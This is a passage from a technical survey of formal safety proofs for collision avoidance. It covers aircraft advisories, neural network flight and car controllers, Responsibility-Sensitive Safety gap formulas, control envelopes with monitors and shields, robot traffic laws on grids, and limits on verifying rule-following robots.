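The game proof gives the intruder more freedom, but it proves only that the first pilot has at least one response that works, whereas the earlier theorem covers every pilot who obeys the advisory. If the intruder in the example levels off, the pilot would have to climb at 3,000 feet per minute to maintain the relative rate of 50 feet per second. That is twice the advised 1,500 feet per minute and more than even the strongest advisory requires.

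In a separate model, the intruder can vary the horizontal closing speed between zero and a fixed maximum but cannot turn round, which shrinks the safe region. If the closing speed in the example could rise to 300 feet per second, the aircraft could be within 500 feet of each other horizontally after 11.7 seconds, when both would be at an altitude of about 300 feet. None of the models covers an intruder that manoeuvres both vertically and horizontally.

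### The work that such proofs take

Proofs of this kind require a lot of human effort. In *Automating Geometric Proofs of Collision Avoidance with Active Corners*, Kheterpal, Tang and Jeannin (2022) say the earlier ACAS X proof took hundreds of hours of human work. Greater realism adds to the effort. The simplest game proof by Cleaveland and colleagues has 163 steps, which a computer checks in 18 seconds. Allowing for follow-up advisories raises this to 3,402 steps and about half an hour, even if the intruder flies straight.

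Part of the work is replacing "for all $t$" with inequalities that a computer can check quickly. Kheterpal and colleagues automated this step. Seen from the side, the protected zone around an aircraft is a rectangle. As the rectangle moves along a path, the edge of the area it sweeps out follows the path of one of its corners or, at a few points, one of its sides. Their program finds which corners matter and produces the inequalities for the ACAS X example in 0.57 seconds. A general-purpose algorithm took 1.1 seconds on this example, but had not finished a drone's turning manoeuvre with symbolic parameters after more than eight hours. The program does not yet produce a proof that a theorem prover can check.

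Another tedious step was carrying the safety proof over from the original condition to the fast inequalities. The two are equivalent only under certain assumptions, such as that the closing speed is not negative, so the researchers could not simply swap them in the proof. *Refactoring-as-Propositions* (Prebet and Platzer, 2026) presents a method that proves the assumptions hold where the swap is made, then transfers the rest of the proof automatically. This cut the step from over 200 proof commands to 16.

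### A neural network checked cube by cube

Checking whole blocks of states instead of single points removes the gaps between stored states. Genin, Papusha and colleagues tried this on a much smaller problem in *Formal Verification of Neural Network Controllers for Collision-Free Flight*. In their simplified two-dimensional game, two aircraft fly towards each other at constant horizontal speed and choose a vertical acceleration at every step. The intruder tries to hit the other aircraft, whose maximum vertical acceleration is a third higher. A small neural network with two layers of 16 neurons, trained by trial and error, controls the escaping aircraft.

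The researchers divided the states into classes. In a "safeable" state, the aircraft can still avoid the intruder after the next step, whatever the network does now. In a "critical" state, it can do so only if the network chooses a suitable acceleration now. In an "unsafe" state, no choice guarantees escape. If the network acts correctly in every critical state, a game that starts in a safeable or critical state never reaches an unsafe one, so checking the critical states is enough.

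A state consists of the relative altitude, the relative vertical speed and the time until the aircraft are in horizontal conflict. Genin and colleagues divided the space of states into 23.2 million cubes, of which 185,000, or 0.8 percent, were critical. In each critical cube, a solver searched for a state where the network's acceleration was outside the safe limits. It verified only 21,400 cubes as safe and found a counterexample in over 90 percent of the rest, or at least 147,000 cubes.

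Only 9.9 percent of randomly sampled scenarios ever visited a critical cube, where the network's decision matters immediately. Of a thousand random tests, only about a hundred would provide any evidence about the decisions that the proof depends on. If all thousand passed, the upper bound on the failure rate would be about 3 percent for scenarios that reach a critical cube, ten times the bound for all scenarios.

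These percentages don't measure how often aircraft would collide. A counterexample is one bad state somewhere in a cube, and a run that visits the cube may miss it. The researchers also rounded the safe limits conservatively to speed up the checks, so some counterexamples may be harmless. Even a wrong choice leads to a collision only if the intruder then takes advantage of it, and real pilots do not try to hit other aircraft. No airliner uses this network. Estimating how often such a controller would fail in flight would also require knowing how often aircraft get into these encounters and how the other pilots behave.

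## Highway driving, where one proof covers every controller that obeys a rule

In *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017), Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua of the self-driving technology company Mobileye argue that it takes far too many miles to find out how often a controller fails by letting it drive and counting the crashes. They instead propose a driving rule and prove that cars never collide if all of them obey it.

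### Thirty billion miles

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues put the probability of a fatal accident at one in a million per hour of human driving. They assume that society will accept only machines that are a thousand times safer, with one fatal accident in a billion hours. If a failure has probability $p$ below 0.1 and a tester draws $1/p$ independent samples, their lemma gives the probability of seeing no failure as

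$$(1-p)^{1/p}\ge e^{-2}\approx 0.135.$$

When failures are rare, the chance of seeing none in a period that averages one is close to $1/e$, or 37 percent. A car that averages one fatal accident per billion hours therefore has about that chance of driving a billion hours without any, which would give it the same fatal-accident record as a car that never crashes.

At an average of 30 miles per hour, a billion hours of driving covers 30 billion miles. Roohi, Kaur and colleagues (2018) calculate in *Self-Driving Vehicle Verification Towards a Benchmark* that this would take 1,000 employees 114 years, driving day and night. Even that is not enough for 95 percent confidence, which requires about 90 billion miles without a fatal accident, according to the zero-failure bound.

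A fleet that had driven 100 million miles without a fatal accident would have spent about 3.3 million hours on the road at the same speed. This would put an upper bound on its rate of 0.9 fatal accidents per million hours, just below the assumed human rate but 900 times the target. If those miles were divided equally among ten versions of the software, the bound for the latest version would be ten times higher. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues point out that changing a single line of the planning software can introduce a new failure, so the mileage count has to restart after each change.

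Miles driven on empty roads are also weak evidence of safety in heavy traffic. Some companies count disengagements, when a human safety driver has to take over, because they happen more often than accidents and so take fewer miles to measure. But the relation between near-accidents and accidents may not hold in the rare, difficult cases that matter most.

A simulator can easily produce billions of miles, but someone has to show that it matches reality. Suppose a manufacturer has done so for one policy, and the simulated and real accident rates differ by less than one in a billion. The manufacturer then installs a new policy that has a one in 100 million chance of making an odd movement that confuses human drivers and causes an accident. The old policy never made this movement, so the simulator may lack any model of how people react to it. The simulator can therefore miss an accident rate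 ten times the target, even though its estimate for the old policy was correct. In the correction by Vincent and colleagues, the bound $\alpha$ on the mismatch between simulation and reality has to hold for every policy in the set, and a comparison for one policy does not establish that.

### A gap that leaves room to stop

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues call their rule Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, or RSS. It turns the legal duty of care, which requires people to take reasonable care not to harm others, into mathematical conditions. The aim is that a car following the rule never causes an accident. The car can still be in one, because a car in the middle lane of a busy highway has others on every side, and if they all close in, it can do nothing to prevent a collision. The only way to avoid such situations is not to drive.

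The simplest condition concerns two cars in one lane. The rear car must keep a gap large enough that it can still stop if the front car suddenly brakes hard. The minimum gap is

$$d_{\min}=\left[v_r\rho+\tfrac{1}{2}a\rho^2+\frac{(v_r+a\rho)^2}{2b_{\min}}-\frac{v_f^2}{2b_{\max}}\right]_+$$

where

- $v_r$ and $v_f$ are the speeds of the rear and front cars,
- $\rho$ is the rear car's response time,
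- $a$ is the most it may accelerate during that time,
- $b_{\min}$ is the weakest braking it may apply afterwards,
- $b_{\max}$ is the strongest braking the front car may apply,
- and the brackets with a plus sign replace a negative result with zero.

The first three terms add up to the distance the rear car covers before it stops, and the last term is the front car's stopping distance. Suppose both cars drive at 20 metres per second (72 kilometres per hour). The rear car responds within half a second, may accelerate at 3 metres per second squared until it responds, and then brakes at 4 metres per second squared. The front car brakes at 8. The rear car needs up to 68.2 metres to stop and the front car needs 25, so the minimum gap is 43.2 metres.

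The formula compares only the places where the two cars stop. This is enough if $b_{\min}$ is smaller than $b_{\max}$, because the gap is then smallest either at the start or when the rear car has stopped. *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (Hasuo, 2022) calls this assumption crucial. If the two braking values in the example are swapped, the formula gives a minimum gap of zero, because the rear car now stops in a shorter distance than the front car. But the rear car is still faster for more than a second after the front car starts to brake, and gains 2.4 metres on it, so it would crash if it started less than 2.4 metres behind.

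### The required response and the proof

The rule lets a car drive freely while its gap to the car ahead is safe. When the gap becomes unsafe, the rear car has a response time $\rho$ to react, during which it may do anything except accelerate by more than $a$. After that, it must brake at $b_{\min}$ or more until the gap is safe again or it has stopped. A stopped car must not set off while the gap is unsafe. The front car must not brake harder than $b_{\max}$ or reverse.

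The proof that the rear car never hits the front car uses induction over successive stretches of time. The cars start with a safe gap. They cannot collide while the gap is safe, because a gap of zero never counts as safe. If the gap becomes unsafe, the rear car responds as required, and by the definition of $d_{\min}$ it has enough room to stop. Either the gap becomes safe again before the rear car stops, or the rear car stops and waits until the gap is safe. In both cases the cars return to a safe gap without colliding, and the argument repeats.

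On a road with several lanes, two cars can collide only if they are too close both along the road and across it. RSS therefore also defines a safe sideways distance, calculated for two cars that steer towards each other during the response time and then stop moving sideways. The response depends on which distance became unsafe last. If two cars are side by side and one drifts towards the other, both must stop moving closer. If one car gets too close behind the other, the rear car must slow down. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues give a similar induction for every pair of cars on such a road, so the proof covers any number of cars.

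Checking pairs of cars is enough because the requirements never conflict. A car works out the highest acceleration it may use given each of the other cars, and takes the lowest of these values. This would fail if the rule also required a car to speed up when another approached fast from behind. A car between two others might then have to accelerate for one and brake for the other.

The controllers that obey Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) form an infinite policy set, which is collision-free if cars start at safe distances and their motion matches the proof's assumptions. The proof still holds when cars on the same road use different controllers from the set, such as a cautious one, an aggressive one and a neural network that nobody understands. After a software update, the manufacturer has to restart the count of test miles but doesn't need a new proof for the rule. It still has to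 show that the updated car obeys the rule.

### Braking, sensing and other drivers

The guarantee depends on numbers that the rear car cannot measure. In the example, if the front car brakes at 10 metres per second squared instead of 8, the rear car needs a gap of 48.2 metres, five metres more than the rule required. A higher assumed $b_{\max}$ covers more cars but makes traffic slower. In the extreme case, the rear car has to treat every car ahead as if it were standing still, and the minimum gap is 68.2 metres. Other reasonable values give a smaller gap, such as the 34.1 metres that results when Hasuo combines the same two braking values with a response time of 0.3 seconds and an acceleration of 2 metres per second squared. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to set the parameters, possibly with different values for robotic and human drivers and for wet or icy roads.

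Roohi and colleagues note that the original definition allows time for a car to respond to danger, but also assumes that the car knows all positions and speeds without delay. Suppose the rear car's information is half a second old. It may then accelerate for half a second before it learns that the gap has become unsafe, and for another half second while it responds. With one full second of acceleration, the minimum gap rises to 62.6 metres, so a gap of 43.2 metres is no longer enough. An obvious repair is to include the sensing delay in $\rho$, but Roohi and colleagues do not consider it clear how to fix the problem, and ask for a formal proof of any solution. They also found that the original wording would forbid a rear car that had once stopped in a dangerous situation from ever moving forward again.

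Sensors can be wrong as well as late. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues propose separate sensor systems, so that at least two can detect any object, and claim that about 100,000 hours of recorded driving are then enough to validate them. To see how that could be enough, suppose a system makes no dangerous error in 100,000 hours. The zero-failure bound then puts its error rate below 3 in 100,000 hours. If two such systems fail independently, the probability that both fail in the same hour is about one in a billion. But they may not fail independently, since heavy fog, for example, could affect both at once. The sensing part of the argument therefore still relies on sampling.

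Other drivers may break the rule. RSS then requires a car to avoid the accident if it can do so without causing another, for example by braking when a neighbour keeps drifting into its lane. The car plans this manoeuvre assuming that the other driver continues as before, so the manoeuvre is not guaranteed to work. The proof of zero collisions applies only if every driver obeys the rule. Hasuo considers zero accidents unrealistic for this reason, but also sees the rule as useful for deciding who is liable after a crash.

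### What later proofs established

The original proofs of RSS are written for human readers, who can overlook errors. Strauss and Mitsch (2023), in *Slow Down, Move Over*, checked the rule for a single lane with KeYmaera X, the theorem prover that Jeannin and colleagues used for ACAS X. Their main invariant compares the points where the two cars would stop if both braked now:

$$x_r+\frac{v_r^2}{2b_{\min}}\le x_f+\frac{v_f^2}{2b_{\max}}.$$

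The rear car, currently at $x_r$, would stop no further along the road than the front car, currently at $x_f$. Every permitted step preserves this condition. Strauss and Mitsch also proved a version for cars driving towards each other, in which both must brake. With the numbers from the example and both braking at 4 metres per second squared, the cars need a gap of 136 metres.

They also proved that the minimum gap cannot be reduced. If the cars start any closer, some behaviour that the assumptions allow leads to a collision. A designer who wants shorter gaps therefore has to change the assumptions, for example with a faster response or better brakes. Strauss and Mitsch left sideways motion for future work, because a car can change from drifting left to drifting right without stopping in between, so the proof cannot follow the same pattern as the others.

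Intersections need their own rules. A car approaching on a side road moves sideways relative to the main road, so the highway rule might make a car on the main road brake for it even though the main-road car has the right of way. Haydon, Bondu and colleagues (2023), in *Formal Verification of Intersection Safety for Automated Driving*, mention a study in which a simulated car behaved dangerously at an intersection even though it used a software library of RSS rules. They attribute this to the library, which in effect applied the single-lane rule at the intersection.

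Haydon and colleagues split the safety claim into a theorem that no collision occurs if all vehicles follow the rules, and an assumption that they do follow them, which manufacturers and the law have to ensure. For the theorem, the researchers studied a car turning across the path of an oncoming car, and asked from which positions and speeds the turning car can safely respond by braking as hard as possible. With some simple hints from the researchers, a program worked backwards from the possible outcomes and derived a condition in a few minutes.

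The oncoming car may accelerate, brake or keep its speed until it sees the other car in its way. To cover all these behaviours, the model follows only the fastest and the slowest possible oncoming car, much as the ACAS X proof follows the lowest path that a pilot may fly. The researchers then simulated 2,916 combinations of positions and speeds with eight behaviours each. None of the 2,296 combinations that satisfied the condition led to a collision. The other 620 did not satisfy it, and 558 of them led to a collision with at least one of the eight behaviours. The remaining 62 may be false alarms, or a behaviour that was not simulated may still cause a collision.

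In some of the 558 cases, only a few of the eight behaviours caused a collision. A tester who picked one behaviour at random would often miss these cases, while the proof catches them however rare the dangerous behaviours are. But the theorem covers only one manoeuvre with one relevant oncoming car, and assumes that both cars keep to their lanes. Accelerating to clear the intersection would need a separate analysis. Hasuo says a huge number of driving scenarios need their own rule.

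In 2022, he also reported that experts often advocated RSS in work on safety standards, and singled out the effort towards the IEEE 2846 standard. For a guarantee on the road, the parties would have to agree on both the form of the rule and the values of its parameters, because those values determine whether a 34-metre gap is safe.

### One proof for every controller inside an envelope

RSS is an example of a control envelope, a description of all the actions that are permitted in each state. Prebet, Teuber and Platzer (2025), in *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X*, explain the idea with a deliberately simple car. It moves along a line, its position is $p$, and it must keep $p$ above zero. The controller can set any velocity $v$ with immediate effect, and runs at least once every $T$ seconds. The envelope permits every velocity for which

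$$p+Tv>0.$$

If the car is 10 metres from zero and $T$ is half a second, it may drive away at any speed or approach at any speed below 20 metres per second.

The invariant is $p>0$, which holds at the start. If the chosen velocity is positive or zero, the car does not get closer to zero. If it is negative, the car is closest to zero just before the controller runs again, at most $T$ seconds later, and the envelope ensures that its position is still positive then. So $p>0$ holds throughout the step and at the start of the next one, and therefore forever.

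Differential dynamic logic, the language of KeYmaera X, expresses the whole claim in one formula:

$$T>0\wedge p>0\;\rightarrow\;\left[\left(v:=*;\;?(p+Tv>0);\;\text{drive}\right)^*\right]\,p>0.$$

The symbols $v:=*$ allow any velocity, and the question mark discards choices that fail the test. "Drive" stands for the equation of motion, which runs for at most $T$ seconds. The star repeats the sequence any number of times, and the square brackets mean that $p>0$ must hold after every possible run.

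The formula does not depend on how a controller picks its velocity, so the proof covers infinitely many controllers. One of them stands still. Another picks a permitted velocity at random. A third runs every $T$ seconds and always approaches at the speed $p/(2T)$, which halves the distance each time. Starting at 10 metres, it is about 1 centimetre from zero after ten steps, but never reaches it. The proof does not cover a controller that always approaches at $2p/T$, which is outside the envelope and would reach zero halfway through its first step.

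Someone still has to show that a concrete controller stays inside the envelope. A technique called ModelPlex turns the envelope into a formula that compares the values before and after a decision. For the simple car, the formula requires the controller to leave the position unchanged, reset its clock, and pick a velocity with $p+Tv>0$. A computer can check this without any information about the controller's inner workings.

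### The envelope for a highway

Prebet and colleagues built such an envelope for the ABZ 2025 case study, a challenge in which a neural network drives a car on a highway. Their model has one straight lane and two cars. The other car may change its acceleration to any value within its physical limits at any time. The controlled car observes it at intervals that may vary but never exceed $T$ seconds, and can always brake with at least a minimum strength. They used a theorem prover to verify that the cars never collide, for a trip of any length and any parameter values that meet a few basic conditions.

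When the controlled car is behind, it may choose any action that would still let it brake in time after the next observation. The gap this requires is the RSS gap, calculated with the action's own acceleration instead of the worst case. With the numbers from the RSS example and $T$ set to half a second, the car may accelerate at 3 metres per second squared only if the gap is more than 43.2 metres. It may keep its speed if the gap is more than 35 metres, and it must brake if the gap is between 25 and 35 metres. Below 25 metres, even immediate braking might not prevent a crash, so the proof excludes such starting states.

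A second theorem covers a controlled car in front of another. The front car stays safe by speeding up, even if the driver behind accelerates recklessly towards it, provided that both cars obey the same speed limit and the front car starts far enough ahead. The two theorems do not combine for a car between two others, because it might have to brake and accelerate at the same time. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues avoided this conflict in RSS by making only the rear car responsible for safety.

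### Monitor, shield or advance proof

A designer can use the formula from ModelPlex in three ways. One is as a run-time monitor, which checks every action before the car carries it out and replaces a forbidden one with a fallback such as braking. Hasuo describes the same arrangement for RSS, with a complex controller for normal driving, a simple one for emergencies, and a module that switches between them. If the available rules cover only some situations, the monitor still protects the car in those.

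A neural network usually ranks several actions, and a shield picks the highest-ranked one that the envelope permits. Suppose the gap is 38 metres and the network ranks "accelerate" first, "keep speed" second and "brake" third. A monitor rejects "accelerate" and applies the brakes, while a shield keeps the speed. Designers can also use a shield during training, so that the network learns only from permitted actions.

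The third option is to verify the network in advance by proving that it picks a permitted action in every state that satisfies the invariant. The car then needs no monitor, which is useful if there is no obvious fallback. The conditions for cars contain squared speeds, which most neural network verifiers can't handle, so Prebet and colleagues used their own tool, NCubeV. Computing time can grow exponentially with the size of the network, and each result holds for only one network.

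For an infinite policy set, monitors and shields are therefore the stronger option. With a correct monitor, any network stays inside the envelope, even one that keeps learning after delivery. The guarantee also requires that the car measures correctly, brakes as assumed and starts in a safe state. In an example from Strauss and Mitsch, a faulty controller accelerates for one step too long. The monitor raises an alarm at that step, when the required response could still have prevented the collision.

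### Two networks that passed their tests

Prebet and colleagues trained two networks in the simulator highway-env and describe both as flawless in their respective simulations. But NCubeV found thousands of regions of states in which each network picks a forbidden action. The researchers then ran simulations from sample states in these regions, once with normal traffic and once with a car ahead that brakes hard.

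| Result | First network | Second network |
|---|---|---|
| Regions with a forbidden action | 14,917 | 11,059 |
| Crashes from these regions in normal traffic | 538 | 4,852 |
| Crashes from these regions behind a braking car | 3,593 | 8,713 |
| Crashes in 1,000 random tests behind a braking car | 996 | 0 |

The first network had rarely encountered a car that braked hard, because the simulated drivers in highway-env rarely do so. The simulator also let the network brake at full strength every time, while the specification allows weaker braking. In 1,000 random tests behind a braking car, all starting from states where a collision was avoidable, the network crashed 996 times. With either a monitor or a shield, it never crashed. The average driving performance score rose from 5.4 to 16.5 in both cases, even though the shield kept the car's speed constant in 6.3 percent of time steps and the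 monitor never did.

The researchers trained the second network with 80 percent of the starting states safe, and at every control step they gave each other car a 15 percent chance of starting an emergency stop. They also made the network smaller, with two layers of 16 neurons, and assumed full braking strength at all times. This network passed all 1,000 random tests behind a braking car. Its unsafe fraction under that test distribution is therefore below 0.3 percent, with 95 percent confidence, by the zero-failure bound. The verifier took 1.9 hours to find the 11,059 regions that contradict the claim that the network is safe in every permitted state.

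Like the number of counterexamples for ACAS X, the number of regions does not measure danger in real traffic. It also does not show which network is better, because the verifier checked the first with two cars and the second with up to five. It assumed that each additional car is slower than the next one ahead.

### When the specification and the simulator disagree

Prebet and colleagues could not apply their proof to the networks that came with the challenge. According to the written specification, the "brake" action always slows a moving car. In the simulator configuration used for those networks, "brake" instead lowered a target speed by 5 metres per second, and a simple controller then moved the car's actual speed towards the target. If the car was driving at 10 metres per second with a target of 20, "brake" changed the target to 15 and the car accelerated. They therefore trained new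 networks in a different configuration, in which the actions matched the specification.

The simulator also occasionally produced speeds outside the permitted range, which would have switched off the shield, so the researchers widened the range the shield accepted. They gave up checking whether the other cars moved as the model predicted, because the mismatch would have disabled the shield in most states.

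Some simulated crashes happened even when the car braked as hard as it could, which the proof rules out. The simulator's time steps caused these false crashes, which numbered 181 for the second network in normal traffic and 40 behind a braking car. For example, if a simulator moves a car at its old speed for a whole step before reducing the speed, a car braking from 20 metres per second travels 1 metre too far at ten steps per second, but only 10 centimetres too far at 100. The false crashes disappeared with shorter steps, but in almost all of these cases the network's own choice of action still led to a crash.

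Prebet and colleagues treated the model as correct and the simulator as wrong because the challenge had a written specification. They concede that this is not always justified. Without such a document, an engineer whose proof and simulation disagree may have to measure the real car to decide which one to change.

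## Traffic laws for robots on a grid, and checking every combination of plans

The proof for Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a rule for continuous motion, depended on an invariant that people had to find. If robots move in whole steps from one grid cell to the next, a computer can instead check every combination of plans that a rule permits.

### Laws that let each robot plan alone

In *On social laws for artificial agent societies*, Shoham and Tennenholtz (1995) studied social laws, which are restrictions on robots' actions that designers fix in advance. A good social law lets each programmer plan for one robot and rely on the others to obey the same law. It must prevent conflicts but still let every robot reach its goals, so it cannot ban all movement. Their motivation was a project to put about 100 mobile robots in one building at Stanford, each programmed by a different member of the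 department. A single programmer for all the robots would have had to revise the programs whenever one joined or left. Without any law, the robots might have had to negotiate at every step. The simplest law they mention is to keep right, which, like keeping left, is safe in a corridor only if every robot does it.

They then prove results for robots on a square grid, where two robots collide if they occupy the same cell. Their first law is for robots without sensors. It lays one closed loop through all the cells and requires every robot to move one cell along it at every step. Since all robots advance together, none catches up with another. But on a 10-by-10 grid, a robot needs 99 steps to reach the cell just behind it. Their second law, for robots that can sense the neighbouring cells, sets up a coarser network of one-way streets and gives priority at junctions to whichever robot arrived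 first. It lets robots plan routes close to the shortest.

### One-way lanes on eight cells

Suppose a grid has two rows of four cells. Robot A wants to go from the top left to the bottom right, and robot B from the bottom right to the top left. Both start at the same time and move one cell per step. The shortest routes take four moves. A can go down in any of the four columns and B can go up in any of them, which gives 16 pairs of routes. In eight of these pairs, both robots change rows in the same half of the grid, left or right, which puts them in the same cell after two steps. There are infinitely many longer plans, because a robot may wait or take detours.

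Suppose a law allows only clockwise driving, so the top row is one-way to the right and the bottom row is one-way to the left. Robots can change rows only at the ends. The law also lets a robot enter a cell only if the cell was empty at the start of the step. These rules remove three of A's four shortest routes and three of B's, along with every plan in which a robot reverses. Each robot keeps one shortest route and can add any number of waits and extra laps to it, so infinitely many plans remain.

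Checking a single step is enough to show that robots following the law never collide. Zhu and Lin (2024) count two kinds of collision on a grid in *On Computing Universal Plans for Partially Observable Multi-Agent Path Finding*: two robots are in the same cell, or they swap cells. Under the law, no robot can enter an occupied cell. Two robots cannot enter the same empty cell at once, because the law permits entry to each cell from only one neighbour. A swap would require one robot to drive anticlockwise, which the law forbids. If no two robots share a cell before a step, none do afterwards, so this is an invariant for any number of robots.

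Robots must also leave the grid when they reach their goals, because a parked robot would block the robots behind it. If all eight cells are full and no robot leaves, none can ever move. The law also lengthens some trips. A robot in the top row whose goal is one cell to the left may need seven moves instead of one.

### Searching for a conflict

Karpas, Shleyfman and Tennenholtz (2017), in *Automated Verification of Social Law Robustness in STRIPS*, automated this kind of check. They describe the world by a finite list of facts, such as "car 1 is in the south-west square" or "the south-west square is clear". An action has preconditions, which are facts that must hold before it, and it makes some facts true and others false. Each robot picks a plan, a fixed sequence of actions that would reach its goal if the robot were alone. The robots then take turns in any order. A law is robust if

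$$\forall\,\pi_1,\dots,\pi_n\text{ that each work alone},\quad \forall\text{ orders of turns}:\quad\text{every robot reaches its goal}.$$

To check this, the researchers use a planner, a program that searches for a sequence of actions that reaches a given goal. The planner controls all the robots and the order of their turns, and looks for a way to make something go wrong. The problem contains a private copy of the facts for each robot and one shared copy. When a robot acts, its private copy changes as if no other robot were present. In the shared copy, the same action may succeed, fail because another robot has changed a fact the action depends on, or never happen because the robot waits forever. The planner must find a sequence in which every robot reaches its goal in its private copy but at least one failure or deadlock occurs in the shared copy.

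Any solution is therefore a counterexample, consisting of plans that each work alone and an order of turns in which they conflict. On the eight-cell grid without a law, in one solution, A moves along the top row, B moves up in the third column, and the order of turns makes A try to enter a cell that B occupies. Karpas and colleagues prove that the planning problem has no solution exactly when the law is robust, provided that every robot can reach its goal alone. Under that condition, a complete search that finds no solution proves that the law is robust, but a search that runs out of time does not.

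The same method can check a stricter condition, in which the other robots may do anything the law permits, even if they never reach their own goals. The method then treats all the others as one robot whose goal is always satisfied.

### Waiting and deadlock

A law can mark a precondition as "wait for". The robot then postpones the action until the precondition holds, instead of failing. Waiting makes sense only for facts that the robot can sense and that other robots can change. It prevents many collisions but can cause a deadlock, in which every unfinished robot is waiting for something that will never happen.

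Karpas and colleagues used the check to design a law for a crossroads where cars arrive from four directions and drive straight through a junction of four squares.

| Law | Result of the check |
|---|---|
| None | Collision |
| Wait until the next square is free | Deadlock |
| Also yield to cars from the right | Deadlock |
| Only cars from the north and south yield to the right, and no car enters a blocked junction | No conflict |

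Under the first waiting rule, four cars can each enter one square of the junction and then wait for the square ahead, which another of the four occupies. When all cars also yield to the right, four cars that arrive together each wait for another. Both deadlocks need all four cars, so no number of tests with two or three cars would find them. Each planner run took a fraction of a second.

The researchers also tried 66 problems adapted from a planning competition, and the planner solved 63 within the five-minute limit. Nobody had designed robust laws for these problems, so the solving times mostly reflect how fast the planner finds conflicts. Proving that no conflict exists can take much longer, because the search has to cover every possibility.

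The check also assumes that robots never change their plans, except by waiting. Tuisov and Karpas (2020), in *Automated verification of social law robustness for reactive agents*, extended it to robots that replan when something goes wrong. Nir, Shleyfman and Karpas (2020), in *Automated Synthesis of Social Laws in STRIPS*, automated the search for a law. Their program runs the check on each candidate law and uses the results to guide the search.

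### Why a finite search is enough

Plans can be arbitrarily long, so there are infinitely many of them, but a finite list of facts allows only finitely many states. If a run visits the same state twice before a conflict, removing the steps between the two visits gives a shorter run that leads to the same conflict. So if any run leads to a conflict, some run reaches that conflict without repeating a state. The search can stop once it has covered every reachable state.

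For A and B on eight cells, each state of the planning problem includes each robot's position in its private copy and in the shared one. This gives at most $8^4$, or 4,096, combinations of positions, not counting some markers for failures and waiting. With five robots, it gives about a billion. *Asimovian Adaptive Agents* (Gordon, 2000) notes that this kind of search takes time exponential in the number of agents. Techniques for reducing the search have handled a system with $10^{120}$ states, but many of these techniques work only for certain kinds of system.

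A finite search can also construct policies. Zhu and Lin computed one policy for each of three robots in two chambers joined by a narrow hallway. The search took 167 seconds, and the policies work from all 5,814 possible combinations of positions. This proves that one joint policy is safe from every start, but it does not show whether any other policy is safe.

A grid model leaves out what happens while robots move between cells. Suppose robots with a radius of 0.25 metres follow the closed-loop law on cells 0.6 metres wide. Robots at the centres of neighbouring cells have a gap of 0.1 metres between them. But when one robot turns out of a corner cell while the next drives into it, their centres are only $0.6/\sqrt{2} \approx 0.42$ metres apart halfway through the step. This is less than their 0.5-metre diameter, so they collide, even though the grid model never has two robots in one cell.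 To prevent this under the same law, the cells would have to be more than 0.71 metres wide. The waiting rule in the eight-cell example avoids the collision because the second robot sets off only after the first has left the corner.

The grid model also has no braking distances, and its robots detect an occupied cell without error or delay. To apply the proof to real robots, a designer has to show that every real movement stays within what the corresponding model step allows.

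### When moves can fail

If a robot's wheels may slip, it can end up in a cell it did not choose, and a law may no longer be able to guarantee that every robot arrives. Fernandez, Probine and colleagues (2026), in *Social Laws for Multi-agent Coordination in Stochastic Environments*, therefore measure how much a robot can lose because of the others. Each robot receives rewards, and all robots move at the same time. Let $E_i$ be the expected total reward of robot $i$ if it follows an optimal policy while the others follow a default policy, usually doing nothing. The environment is $\alpha$-robust, for some $\alpha$ above 0 and at most 1, if

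$$\text{expected reward of robot } i\;\ge\;\alpha E_i\quad\text{for every } i$$

whenever each robot follows a policy that would be optimal if it were alone. With $\alpha$ at 0.9, a robot that ignores the others in its planning still gets on average at least 90 percent of what it expected, provided that the others plan in the same way and obey the law.

In the first example, two robots on a two-by-two grid want to swap diagonally opposite corners. Arriving is worth 1 and colliding is worth 0. Without a law, neither robot can guarantee itself more than 0, because the other might run into it. If the law allows them to drive only clockwise, both arrive and receive 1.

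To calculate $\alpha$, the researchers first find every action that is optimal for each robot alone in each state. For each robot $i$, they then find the combination of these actions that gives it the lowest expected reward, $F_i$. The largest $\alpha$ that holds is the smallest ratio $F_i/E_i$. A robot may choose at random between equally good actions, so there can be infinitely many optimal policies, and the calculation covers all of them.

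The tests used grids with two rows and varying lengths. Robots that had to swap corners had many equally good routes, and $\alpha$ was low. A clockwise traffic law raised $\alpha$ to 1 when moves always succeeded. When moves could fail, $\alpha$ was below 1 in every scenario, with or without the law.

In another experiment, robots could drive fast and risk slipping, or drive slowly at a higher penalty per step. A law requiring slow driving improved the guaranteed result for robots passing each other in opposite lanes. When robots swapped corners under the clockwise law, requiring slow driving improved the result on short grids but worsened it on long ones. A law can therefore increase $\alpha$ and still leave the robots worse off, because it also reduces what they could achieve alone.

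An environment with $\alpha$ below 1 can still have collisions. If arriving is worth 1, crashing is worth 0, and a robot on its own would always arrive, an $\alpha$ of 0.99 allows it to crash in up to 1 percent of runs. Unlike a certificate from random sampling, this limit holds for every combination of optimal policies.

The calculation requires the optimal value of every state for every robot, or at least upper and lower bounds on it. The designer must therefore know what each robot is trying to achieve, which may be difficult if the robots come from different manufacturers. The guarantee also doesn't cover a robot that takes a slightly longer route than necessary, unless the designer widens the calculation to include near-optimal policies. The check by Karpas and colleagues covers every plan that reaches the goal, however inefficient.

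### Programs that no observer can check

These checks assume that the robots obey the law. *Impossibility Results for the Online Verification of Ethical and Legal Behaviour* (van Leeuwen and Wiedermann, 2021) proves that, given some assumptions about how people program robots, no method can tell for every robot whether it will keep to a given rule, even if an observer can read the robot's program and watch the robot.

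The first proof relies on the halting problem: no algorithm can determine, for every computer program, whether it will eventually stop. Suppose a robot has one set of actions that always obeys the rule and another that sometimes breaks it. Its designer adds an arbitrary computation that runs in the background, 100 steps per control cycle, so that the robot still reacts on time. If the computation ever stops, the robot switches to the second set of actions. The robot therefore obeys the rule forever if and only if the computation never stops. An algorithm that could classify every such robot would solve the halting problem, so no such algorithm exists. Watching the robot for a finite time can't establish that it will always obey the rule, because the computation may stop later.

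This proof requires a robot with unlimited memory. With limited memory, the background computation has only finitely many states, so it must eventually stop or repeat. The second proof also covers robots with limited memory, and concerns the messages they send each other. Suppose a checker predicts whether a robot's next message will obey the rule, and the robot runs the checker on its own program. If the checker predicts a permitted message, the robot sends a forbidden one, and vice versa, so the prediction is always wrong.

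This works only if the robot can consult the checker. So for robots with limited memory, the theorem rules out only checkers that are small and fast enough for a robot to run. A much larger computer could in principle still search all the robot's states.

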